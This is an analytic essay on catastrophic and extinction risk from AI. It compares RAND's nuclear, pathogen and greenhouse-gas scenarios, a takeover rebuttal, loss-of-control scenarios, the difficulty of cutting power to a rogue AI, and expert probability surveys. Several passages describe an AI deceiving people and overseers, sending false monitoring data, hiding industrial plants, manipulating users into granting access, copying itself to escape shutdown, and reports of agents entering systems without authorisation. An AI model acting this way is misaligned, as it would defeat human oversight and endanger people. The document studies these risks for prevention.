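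An AI-designed sequence with no natural counterpart can't be judged only by its resemblance to known threats. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* points out that the phage study doesn't establish that current screening systems would miss a dangerous design. King and colleagues weren't testing screening, and their viruses were harmless to people. Regulators would need separate tests to find out whether screening would catch a dangerous design.

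Righetti's model gives a rough estimate of how effective screening would have to be. If AI crosses his thresholds, the yearly risk from attackers with science or engineering degrees rises about 22-fold. Screening is one form of detection, and detection alone would cancel that rise only if the share of attackers who go undetected fell from 33 percent to about 1.5 percent. Voluntary screening by some suppliers is unlikely to achieve that. A universal requirement might come closer, and it would also reduce the risk from trained biologists, who need AI's help least.

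## Could AI cause human extinction? RAND's three scenarios

At the upper end of Righetti's range, an AI-assisted epidemic would kill 10 million people, or about one in 800, which is far short of extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether AI could cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. They concluded that this would be very hard but that they couldn't rule it out.

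Vermeer explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. The collapse of civilisation didn't count if enough people survived to rebuild the population. The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and set aside whether it would try. (The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the scenarios war games, but they were written analyses, unlike the games that Payne had language models play.)

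One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, but finding none among these three doesn't prove it, because the team may have overlooked one.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach a widely dispersed population | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
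| Pathogens | Communities that isolate themselves | Possible, but the researchers couldn't tell how likely |
| Extreme heating | Making huge amounts of gas without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The warheads could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. The 1962 US war plan would have killed an estimated 285 million people, about 9 percent of those alive at the time, which would have been an immense catastrophe but far from extinction.

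Pathogens come closer to causing extinction. One that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 5,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million people. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach that death rate. But people would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill the communities that the disease had missed.

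The number of survivors is a poor guide to whether the species would recover. If those 800,000 people were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, probably with no running water and no doctor. An island that the disease never reached would have a much better chance, with its families, farms and skills intact. Dispersal helps mainly because some whole communities may escape the disaster. According to the RAND report, a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and an attacker could combine methods, for example by firing nuclear weapons at the places where people had survived.

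Forecasters also expect humanity to survive an engineered pandemic, though they disagree about the chance of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses results from a forecasting tournament that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left. If a genetically engineered pandemic happens, superforecasters' estimates imply a 0.2 percent chance that it ends in extinction, and experts' estimates imply a 3.9 percent chance. Both derived figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant.

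Spreading out would not protect people from extreme heating. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this a "potential falsification" of the team's hypothesis, but the researchers could not say what AI would contribute to the heating.

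Secrecy would be difficult on that scale. Making 300 megatons in ten years means making about 82,000 tonnes a day. In 2018, scientists reported that atmospheric measurements showed unexplained emissions of roughly 13,000 tonnes a year of CFC-11, a banned gas. If the plants in the RAND scenario leaked just 0.1 percent of their output, they would release more than twice as much. Someone would probably notice, but stopping production would also require finding the plants and being able to close them.

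### What an AI would need

The RAND researchers list four requirements for an AI to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

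Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four to succeed, which seems too strict for the heating scenario. Once the gases were in the air, the planet would keep warming even if the AI had stopped running, and The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this scenario doesn't include survival without people.

The kind of physical control an AI would need differs in each scenario. It would most likely reach nuclear weapons through computer networks, without needing a robot. To spread a pathogen, it would need either generally capable robots or human helpers. For the gases, it would have to direct industrial-scale chemical manufacturing, some of which it could order from companies that didn't know what the product was for. Persuasion can therefore partly replace a direct connection to equipment, so an AI that could recruit people would still have other routes if it were kept out of control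 rooms.

Robots could give AI more direct ways to cause harm. A separate RAND publication on robotics warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also says that the benefits of robots are likely to outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the danger if owners apply them properly.

The objective is the requirement most open to dispute. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that catastrophic risk from AI doesn't require hostility or an explicit intention to harm. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions, because Sienicki and Sienicki count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes, as well as extinction. A careless arms race could plausibly cause a collapse,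 but it is much less likely to kill all the survivors.

RAND's argument about intent is even weaker for the gases. RAND reasons that production on the necessary scale couldn't be unintentional, because the AI would have to hide it from people. But hiding it shows only that the AI is avoiding interference. An AI that wanted the factories for another purpose and didn't care about the heating would have the same reason to hide them.

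### Why RAND gives no probability

The study tests whether extinction is possible, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely it is. Vermeer also distrusts the available estimates, which often put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. In a 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion column, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, he calls them "prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the similar objection that no validated model or method produces these numbers.

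Multiplying the chances of the four requirements wouldn't solve the problem, because the requirements may not be independent. If they are independent and each has a 10 percent chance of being met this century, the chance of all four being met is 0.01 percent. If a single advance in AI would bring all of them, the chance is 10 percent, a thousand times higher. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

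Current estimates vary widely too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. It also describes a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 0.5 percent chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5 percent chance by 2050. Extinction would kill more than eight times as many people, so the systems' estimates for it should be lower still.

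Vermeer declines to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but his argument against halting AI development depends on it. He says people shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That may be right if the chance is one in a million, but it would be hard to defend at one in twenty. His other recommendations avoid this problem, because fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would all lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI is the cause.

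### An AI that takes control first

The main published reply is the Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, written a month after the study. The Observatory sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined, and doubts that researchers can predict the plans of an AI much more intelligent than themselves. It also thinks RAND overlooked the most important route, in which an AI first gains lasting control over people and can then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

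Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The deaths amounted to about 0.01 percent of the population. The same proportion of the world's population today would be about a million people, the threshold Maas and colleagues used for a global catastrophe.

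Rotterdam is good evidence that people may surrender after few deaths, but poor evidence about permanent control. Germany had an army in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, yet the occupation ended after five years because countries Germany had not conquered kept fighting. To keep control permanently, an AI would need people or machines to enforce its orders, and no opponent anywhere could be left strong enough to reverse the takeover. Dispersal would also make this harder, because people live in many countries with separate governments and armed forces.

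The Observatory has a better argument about what would happen after an AI took control. An AI that already controlled governments and industry wouldn't need to hide chemical plants, could order communities out of isolation, and could take decades to cause extinction. RAND's obstacles apply mostly to an attacker whom people can still oppose, so they are much less reassuring about an AI too powerful to oppose.

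The Observatory describes the takeover itself only in outline. It suggests that AI could manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or steal money and hire people to do what it needed. It admits that this is speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. Even permanent control wouldn't make extinction inevitable, because the AI would still need a reason to kill everyone. Many people would consider such a loss of control catastrophic even if nobody died, but RAND's definition excludes it.

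The two sides agree more than the titles of their articles suggest. The Observatory approves of RAND's focus on what AI could do rather than what it would want. It also points out that the full report treats two nuclear dangers as serious: an AI could deceive the officials who can order a launch, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons.

### Hardware and power without people

An AI that killed the people who maintain its infrastructure would soon struggle to keep running. In the pathogen scenario, the RAND researchers expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" as people died. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Power stations need fuel and repairs, and the grid would become harder to balance as its customers died.

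How long the AI would have to keep running depends on what it still had to do. A data centre that lost 5 percent of its remaining servers each year, with nobody replacing them, would still have about 60 percent after ten years and 8 percent after fifty. That might leave the AI enough time to search for survivors. A power or cooling failure is more likely to stop it early, because one failed pump or transformer can shut down a whole building. Solar panels and batteries would avoid the need for fuel, but they also wear out and need repairs.

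To last indefinitely, an AI would need machines that could mine and refine materials, make new chips, build power equipment and repair one another. No AI system has anything close to this today. The chip industry depends on specialised suppliers in many countries, so robots that could carry boxes or weld car parts could do only a small part of its work.

In the Observatory's scenario, however, people would keep maintaining the hardware while the AI built their replacements. The AI's need for human labour would then delay extinction but might not prevent it. It would also give people some power over the AI while the AI depended on them, if they knew what was happening and could act together.

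### Turning scenarios into economic damage

Most imagined losses of control are much less severe than extinction. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collected 12 concrete scenarios from the literature. They plotted each by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They used economic impact as a stand-in for both, on scales from 0 to 100 that they call arbitrary, and sorted the results into three degrees:

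- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the US government's threshold for a national-level event.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Measuring harm in money makes very different scenarios comparable, but it is a poor guide to how long the harm lasts. The 2010 Flash Crash caused huge but brief losses, while a failure that cost much less could do permanent damage.

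Money also stops being a useful measure near the top of the scale. Righetti's figures imply about $8 million per death, so the deaths of 8.2 billion people would cost about $66 quadrillion. That is several hundred times the world's yearly economic output, and no economy would be left to bear the loss. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain for their method. Their chart therefore can't settle the dispute between RAND and the Observatory, which is largely about an AI that gains control and leaves people alive for a time.

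The playbook is more useful on prevention. Stix and colleagues focus on three things an operator can decide without knowing an AI system's capabilities or inclinations: where to use it, what means of acting to give it, and what it has permission to do with them. They recommend granting only the permissions each task needs and checking for failures that could cascade between connected systems.

A hypothetical example shows how such limits can reduce harm. An AI agent manages batteries at 20 sites, and a serious malfunction costs $5 million per site. If the agent can change every site at once, a single malfunction can cost $100 million. If it can change only one site at a time, and a separate program must confirm that the site is stable before the agent changes another, the cost is $5 million. With a 1 percent chance of a malfunction each year, the limit cuts expected harm from $1 million to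 $50,000 a year without making the agent more reliable.

Such limits protect only if the AI can't get around them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate users into granting more access, while commercial pressure also pushes operators to grant it. The Los Angeles Times column reports that in 2026 AI agents entered the systems of real organisations without authorisation, and that in one case OpenAI's agents took data from the AI platform Hugging Face. The column describes no damage to physical equipment, but the incidents show that an agent can reach more than its formal permissions allow.

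Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society will face a threat of losing control of AI at some point. They expect AI to gain enough access and capability that a malfunction or a harmful goal could create such a threat, and they think nobody can guarantee that neither will occur. But even a small yearly risk adds up over a century, so the threat could be likely eventually without being likely in any given year. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for an emergency, but it doesn't show that the emergency would end in extinction, and they give no probability for any of their scenarios.

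### Cutting the power

If an AI system escaped control, the obvious last resort would be to turn off its electricity. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper from October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly and lawfully. If the company involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, which takes time.

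Colgan and colleagues place a grid cut-off last among six responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. Before that, the developer could detect the problem, revoke the system's access or shut down the model. The data centre's operator could switch off the building, or network companies could disconnect it from the internet. Each step can fail. For example, the developer may not control every copy of the model, and many private companies would have to cooperate to block every network connection.

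These failures may also occur together. A capable AI system could deceive the people responsible for stopping it or send them false monitoring data, so that several safeguards fail for the same reason. Colgan and colleagues warn that an adversarial system would try to make this happen.

Even a lawful order to cut the power might not stop the AI. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to find the right building, which may be difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can be done at smaller, less visible sites. If the AI could copy itself to other computers faster than officials could issue an order, cutting the power would probably achieve little.

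The finding has limited relevance to extinction. Colgan and colleagues mainly consider a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and they accept that a government might quickly ignore legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Backup generators and copies of the AI abroad would still be a problem, so the AI could be hard to switch off within a few days, although it would need people to keep its hardware running over several years.

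## Why the estimates differ

RAND gave no probability for extinction, and GovAI gave none for a $100 billion attack on the grid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a much larger study, does give probabilities for dangers of this kind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The experts who rated weapons and cyberattacks estimated, on average, a 21 percent chance that AI would lead to a catastrophe of that kind between 2025 and 2030.

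That is 14 times the 1.5 percent chance of an epidemic that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute study gave if AI matched a top team of virologists. But the two figures cover different lengths of time and different kinds of harm.

### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people said they did.

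For each risk, MIT FutureTech's survey had experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who put 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic was giving a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If a risk could cause several types of harm, experts had to base their answer on the worst one.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

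| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0 percent | 12 percent |
| Power centralization | 18.0 percent | 11 percent |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |
| False information | 12.8 percent | Between 5 and 10 percent |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm and inequality, but none fell below 5 percent.

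Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures, because they didn't ask for a joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs in both of the first two rows.

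The fall from 21 to 12 percent doesn't show which safeguards would work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined strict export controls and another a voluntary code. The FRI study, by contrast, specified its safeguards.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk reached the top level if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who expected enormous financial losses from hacking but no deaths could therefore give the top level a high probability. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", which leaves out the financial criterion.

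The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it looks. One expert wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed "the $20b per year catastrophic economic impact level". The published scale has no such level, but $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, so the expert was probably adding up five years of losses. The question allowed that reading, since it asked about harm over the whole period and didn't require a single event. Under that reading, ordinary cybercrime could add up to a catastrophe without any single memorable attack. GovAI's $100 billion, by contrast, is the damage from one attack on the grid.

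The scale is similarly ambiguous about blackouts. It describes catastrophic infrastructure damage as "continental to global infrastructure collapse" and gives "multiple countries without power" as an example. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal fits the example but not the description, so whether an expert counted it as catastrophic would depend on which they used.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They note that the harms at each level may not be equally bad, and that a $50 billion loss falls into a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic". They also say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". This weakens their argument that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many frameworks for managing risk. They cite guidelines for dams, but those were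 written for engineers who can inspect a dam and study the record of past failures.

The survey also has no baseline. The experts judged how much harm would come from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, but not how much harm AI would add compared with a world without it. Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a forum post by one of the researchers, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might be associated with existing dangers without adding much to them. The survey data don't show whether this is the case.

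### Which sectors the experts considered vulnerable

Experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, reports that information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable to most risks. Experts agreed that national security was extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks, and to dangerous capabilities. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Agriculture and manufacturing mostly scored 2 or 3.

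These ratings are of little use for judging power grids. Saeri and colleagues put utilities in the same sector as shops, warehouses and transport, so one rating covers both grid operators and supermarkets. The overall ranking also averages across all 24 risks, many of which have nothing to do with machinery. A sector that handles news or money will score high on disinformation or fraud even if it operates no dangerous equipment.

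The definition of vulnerability also gives the same sectors higher ratings, because half of it is exposure, meaning how much people and operations interact with AI or depend on it. A waterworks without AI would score low on exposure, but attackers can still use AI against it, so a low rating is not very reassuring.

### Putting the figures on one time scale

A probability over five years can't be compared directly with a probability for one year. If the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent of the others, then

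*risk over n years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)ⁿ*

*yearly risk = 1 − (1 − risk over n years)^(1/n)*

A 21 percent risk over five years is about 4.6 percent a year, because 0.954 to the fifth power is 0.79. A risk of 1.5 percent a year is about 7.3 percent over five years.

| Estimate | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, business as usual | 4.6 percent | **21 percent** |
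| Weapons and cyberattacks, with mitigations | 2.5 percent | **12 percent** |
| Human-caused epidemic, FRI baseline | **0.3 percent** | 1.5 percent |
| Human-caused epidemic, if AI matches top virologists | **1.5 percent** | 7.3 percent |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker with AI, Righetti's model | **1.05 percent** | 5.1 percent |

(Bold marks the published figures.)

On a common scale, the 14-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. But this comparison assumes a constant yearly risk for simplicity. Yearly risks of 1, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 percent also give a five-year risk of about 21 percent, and someone who expects AI to keep improving would probably choose rising risks like these. The FRI forecast was for 2028 alone, so its five-year version assumes that the risk is the same in every other year.

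Even the remaining threefold gap doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree, because they answered different questions and could have given these answers with identical beliefs about AI. The FRI question was about epidemics only. The survey's category also includes malware, autonomous weapons and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which raises its figure. The survey's threshold for deaths is ten times higher, which lowers the figure, but financial or intangible harm can also qualify, which raises it again. The FRI forecast is conditional on AI reaching a particular test score, while the survey's condition is about what governments and companies do.

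FRI also reported the median answer, while Saeri and colleagues reported the mean. Suppose that all 84 specialists answered the question on weapons and cyberattacks, and that 74 of them said 10 percent and the other ten said 100 percent. The median would be 10 percent, but the mean would be about 21 percent. Experts who believe that cybercrime has already passed the threshold could raise the mean in this way. The published interval of 15.1 to 27.5 percent describes the uncertainty in the mean, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

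Some of the difference may come from who took part. Saeri and colleagues could trace 826 of their invitations, of which 163 led to a completed survey. They also accepted volunteers through a public form. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

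### Superforecasters and specialists on engineered pathogens

The best-known example of that pattern is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast threats to humanity, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post by Williams, reports the results for diseases. The table gives the median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen by 2100.

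| Harm | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 percent of humanity dies within five years | 4 percent | 10.25 percent | 2.6 |
| At least 10 percent dies within five years ("catastrophe") | 0.8 percent | 3 percent | 3.8 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain ("extinction") | 0.01 percent | 1 percent | 100 |

The two groups differ by less than a factor of four on the chance of a catastrophe, but by a factor of 100 on extinction. So they disagree mostly about how bad the worst outbreaks could get. Dividing the medians gives a rough idea of this. Superforecasters implied that about one such catastrophe in 80 would end in extinction, and the biorisk experts implied one in three. (These ratios start from a disaster that has already killed a tenth of humanity, so they aren't chances for engineered pandemics in general.)

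The expert figures in the last two rows come from only seven biorisk experts, so each median is one person's answer. FRI kept those questions out of the main tournament because it worried that written arguments could give others dangerous ideas. It asked them in a separate survey, which the seven experts and 73 superforecasters completed at the end. FRI had also recruited partly among people who study existential risk, and Williams cautions that the group doesn't represent biorisk experts as a whole.

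The experts' forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median expert predicted zero bioweapons attacks that kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, whether by states or by other attackers. The superforecasters, who were less worried overall, predicted 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by others. Some of the risk in the experts' 3 percent estimate may fall between 2050 and 2100, or come from causes that the question left out. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen itself, or may not have connected their overall estimate to the specific ways a catastrophe could happen.

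The superforecasters expected 0.188 events in about 28 years, or roughly 0.7 percent a year. That is more than twice the 0.3 percent baseline in the later FRI study, which had the same threshold for deaths and probably counted accidents as well. The later group contained different people, and an expected number of events isn't quite the same as a probability. Still, if answers to two such similar questions can differ twofold, a twofold or threefold gap between less similar questions may not mean much.

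Many arguments in the tournament were about what to count. Some teams wanted a historical rate based only on confirmed, successful uses of bioweapons, while others wanted to include attempts, suspected cases or near misses. Most chose the narrow count, which gave a rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions, and then had to decide how far above zero to set their estimates. Many participants doubted that anyone would want a weapon that can't be aimed. Others expected technology to make pathogens cheaper to produce and easier to target.

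A higher threshold can also explain much of the gap between the tournament and the MIT survey. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths instead of one million. In the rough model of disasters with the exponent −*α*, raising the threshold 800-fold would reduce the survey's 21 percent to 0.35 percent if *α* were about 0.6, and to 0.01 percent if it were about 1.1. Both values are plausible for disasters. But much of the 21 percent may have nothing to do with deaths, so the match could be a coincidence.

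### Who forecast AI progress better

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Four of them were about AI benchmarks: how well AI would score on three written tests, and whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better than either the specialists or the superforecasters had expected. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 8.6 and 2.3 percent.

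The specialists did better on these four questions, though neither group did well. This is some reason to distrust a superforecaster's low estimate if it depends on slow progress in AI. It is a much weaker reason to prefer the biorisk experts' 1 percent estimate for extinction, because forecasting results on mathematics tests doesn't require knowledge of how epidemics end.

On the climate questions, by contrast, specialists were less accurate than superforecasters. Specialists expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also further off on the cost of green hydrogen. They may expect more from technology in general, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups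 were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple forecast of no change.

FRI also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views about the long-term risks. The tournament therefore can't yet show whether to believe the 0.01 percent estimate or the 1 percent estimate. More questions resolve in 2030, but the extinction forecasts run to 2100.

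### The main estimates compared

The next table sets out what each of the main estimates measures. An arrow shows the change from the baseline when the condition holds.

| Event and source | Threshold | Period | Condition | Respondents | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic (FRI, 2025) | Over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | AI matches a top team of virologists | 46 experts, median | 0.3% → 1.5% | A world with more capable AI; no physical connection |
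| Human-caused epidemic (Parry and colleagues) | Over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 | Half of novices with AI complete laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 77 forecasters, median | 0.3% → 1.3% | A world with more practical uplift; no physical connection |
| Epidemic started by lone attackers (Righetti) | Over 10,000 deaths within three years | One year | AI crosses two ability thresholds, no new safeguards | One researcher's model | 0.15% → 1.05% | Uplift from AI; no physical connection |
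| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or civilisational-scale intangible harm | 2025–2030 | Business as usual; pragmatic mitigations | Up to 84 experts, mean | 21%; 12% | AI risk in general |
| Engineered pathogen, catastrophe (Williams) | At least 10% of humanity dead | By 2100 | None | 73 superforecasters; 7 biorisk experts, medians | 0.8%; 3% | Nothing specific to AI |
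| Engineered pathogen, extinction (Williams) | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | None | The same | 0.01%; 1% | Nothing specific to AI |
| Attack on the US grid (GovAI) | $100 billion from one attack | None given | AI helps the attackers | One analyst | No probability | Uplift, discussed without figures |
| Human extinction caused by AI (RAND) | Too few survivors to rebuild the population | None given | AI aims at extinction | Three researchers | No probability | Physical control is one of four requirements, with no estimate of its effect |

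None of these estimates isolates the effect of a physical connection. The three forecasts with arrows compare weaker AI with stronger AI, and in all of them a person reads the advice and does the laboratory work by hand. The survey combines AI that advises attackers with AI that controls weapons. The tournament's pathogen questions didn't mention AI.

To isolate the effect of the physical connection, researchers would have to keep the AI the same and change only what it can control. They could ask forecasters for the yearly chance of a blackout above a stated size if an AI system recommends switching actions to a grid operator, and then if the same system carries them out itself. If the answers were, say, 0.5 and 0.8 percent, the connection would account for the difference of 0.3 percentage points. RAND's grid simulation and the Idaho National Laboratory rankings come closest to this, but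 the simulation can't produce a blackout and the rankings contain no probabilities.

### A review of evidence instead of a probability

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, avoids these difficulties by not giving an overall probability of catastrophe. It describes what AI systems can do, what evidence exists for each kind of harm and where it is missing. Saeri and colleagues call it a catalogue of threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control.

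A review like this can report that AI passes written biology tests while evidence from real laboratories is thin, without combining the two findings into one number. It is also easier to check than a survey of experts, because readers can look up the experiments behind a finding. Some of the survey experts' written reasons are available too, but many are judgements about the future that nobody can test yet. The disadvantage of a review is that it doesn't estimate how likely each disaster is, which governments need to know when deciding how to spend limited money. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood as well as impact. A minister choosing between spare transformers and DNA screening will end up guessing at the likelihoods if nobody provides an estimate.
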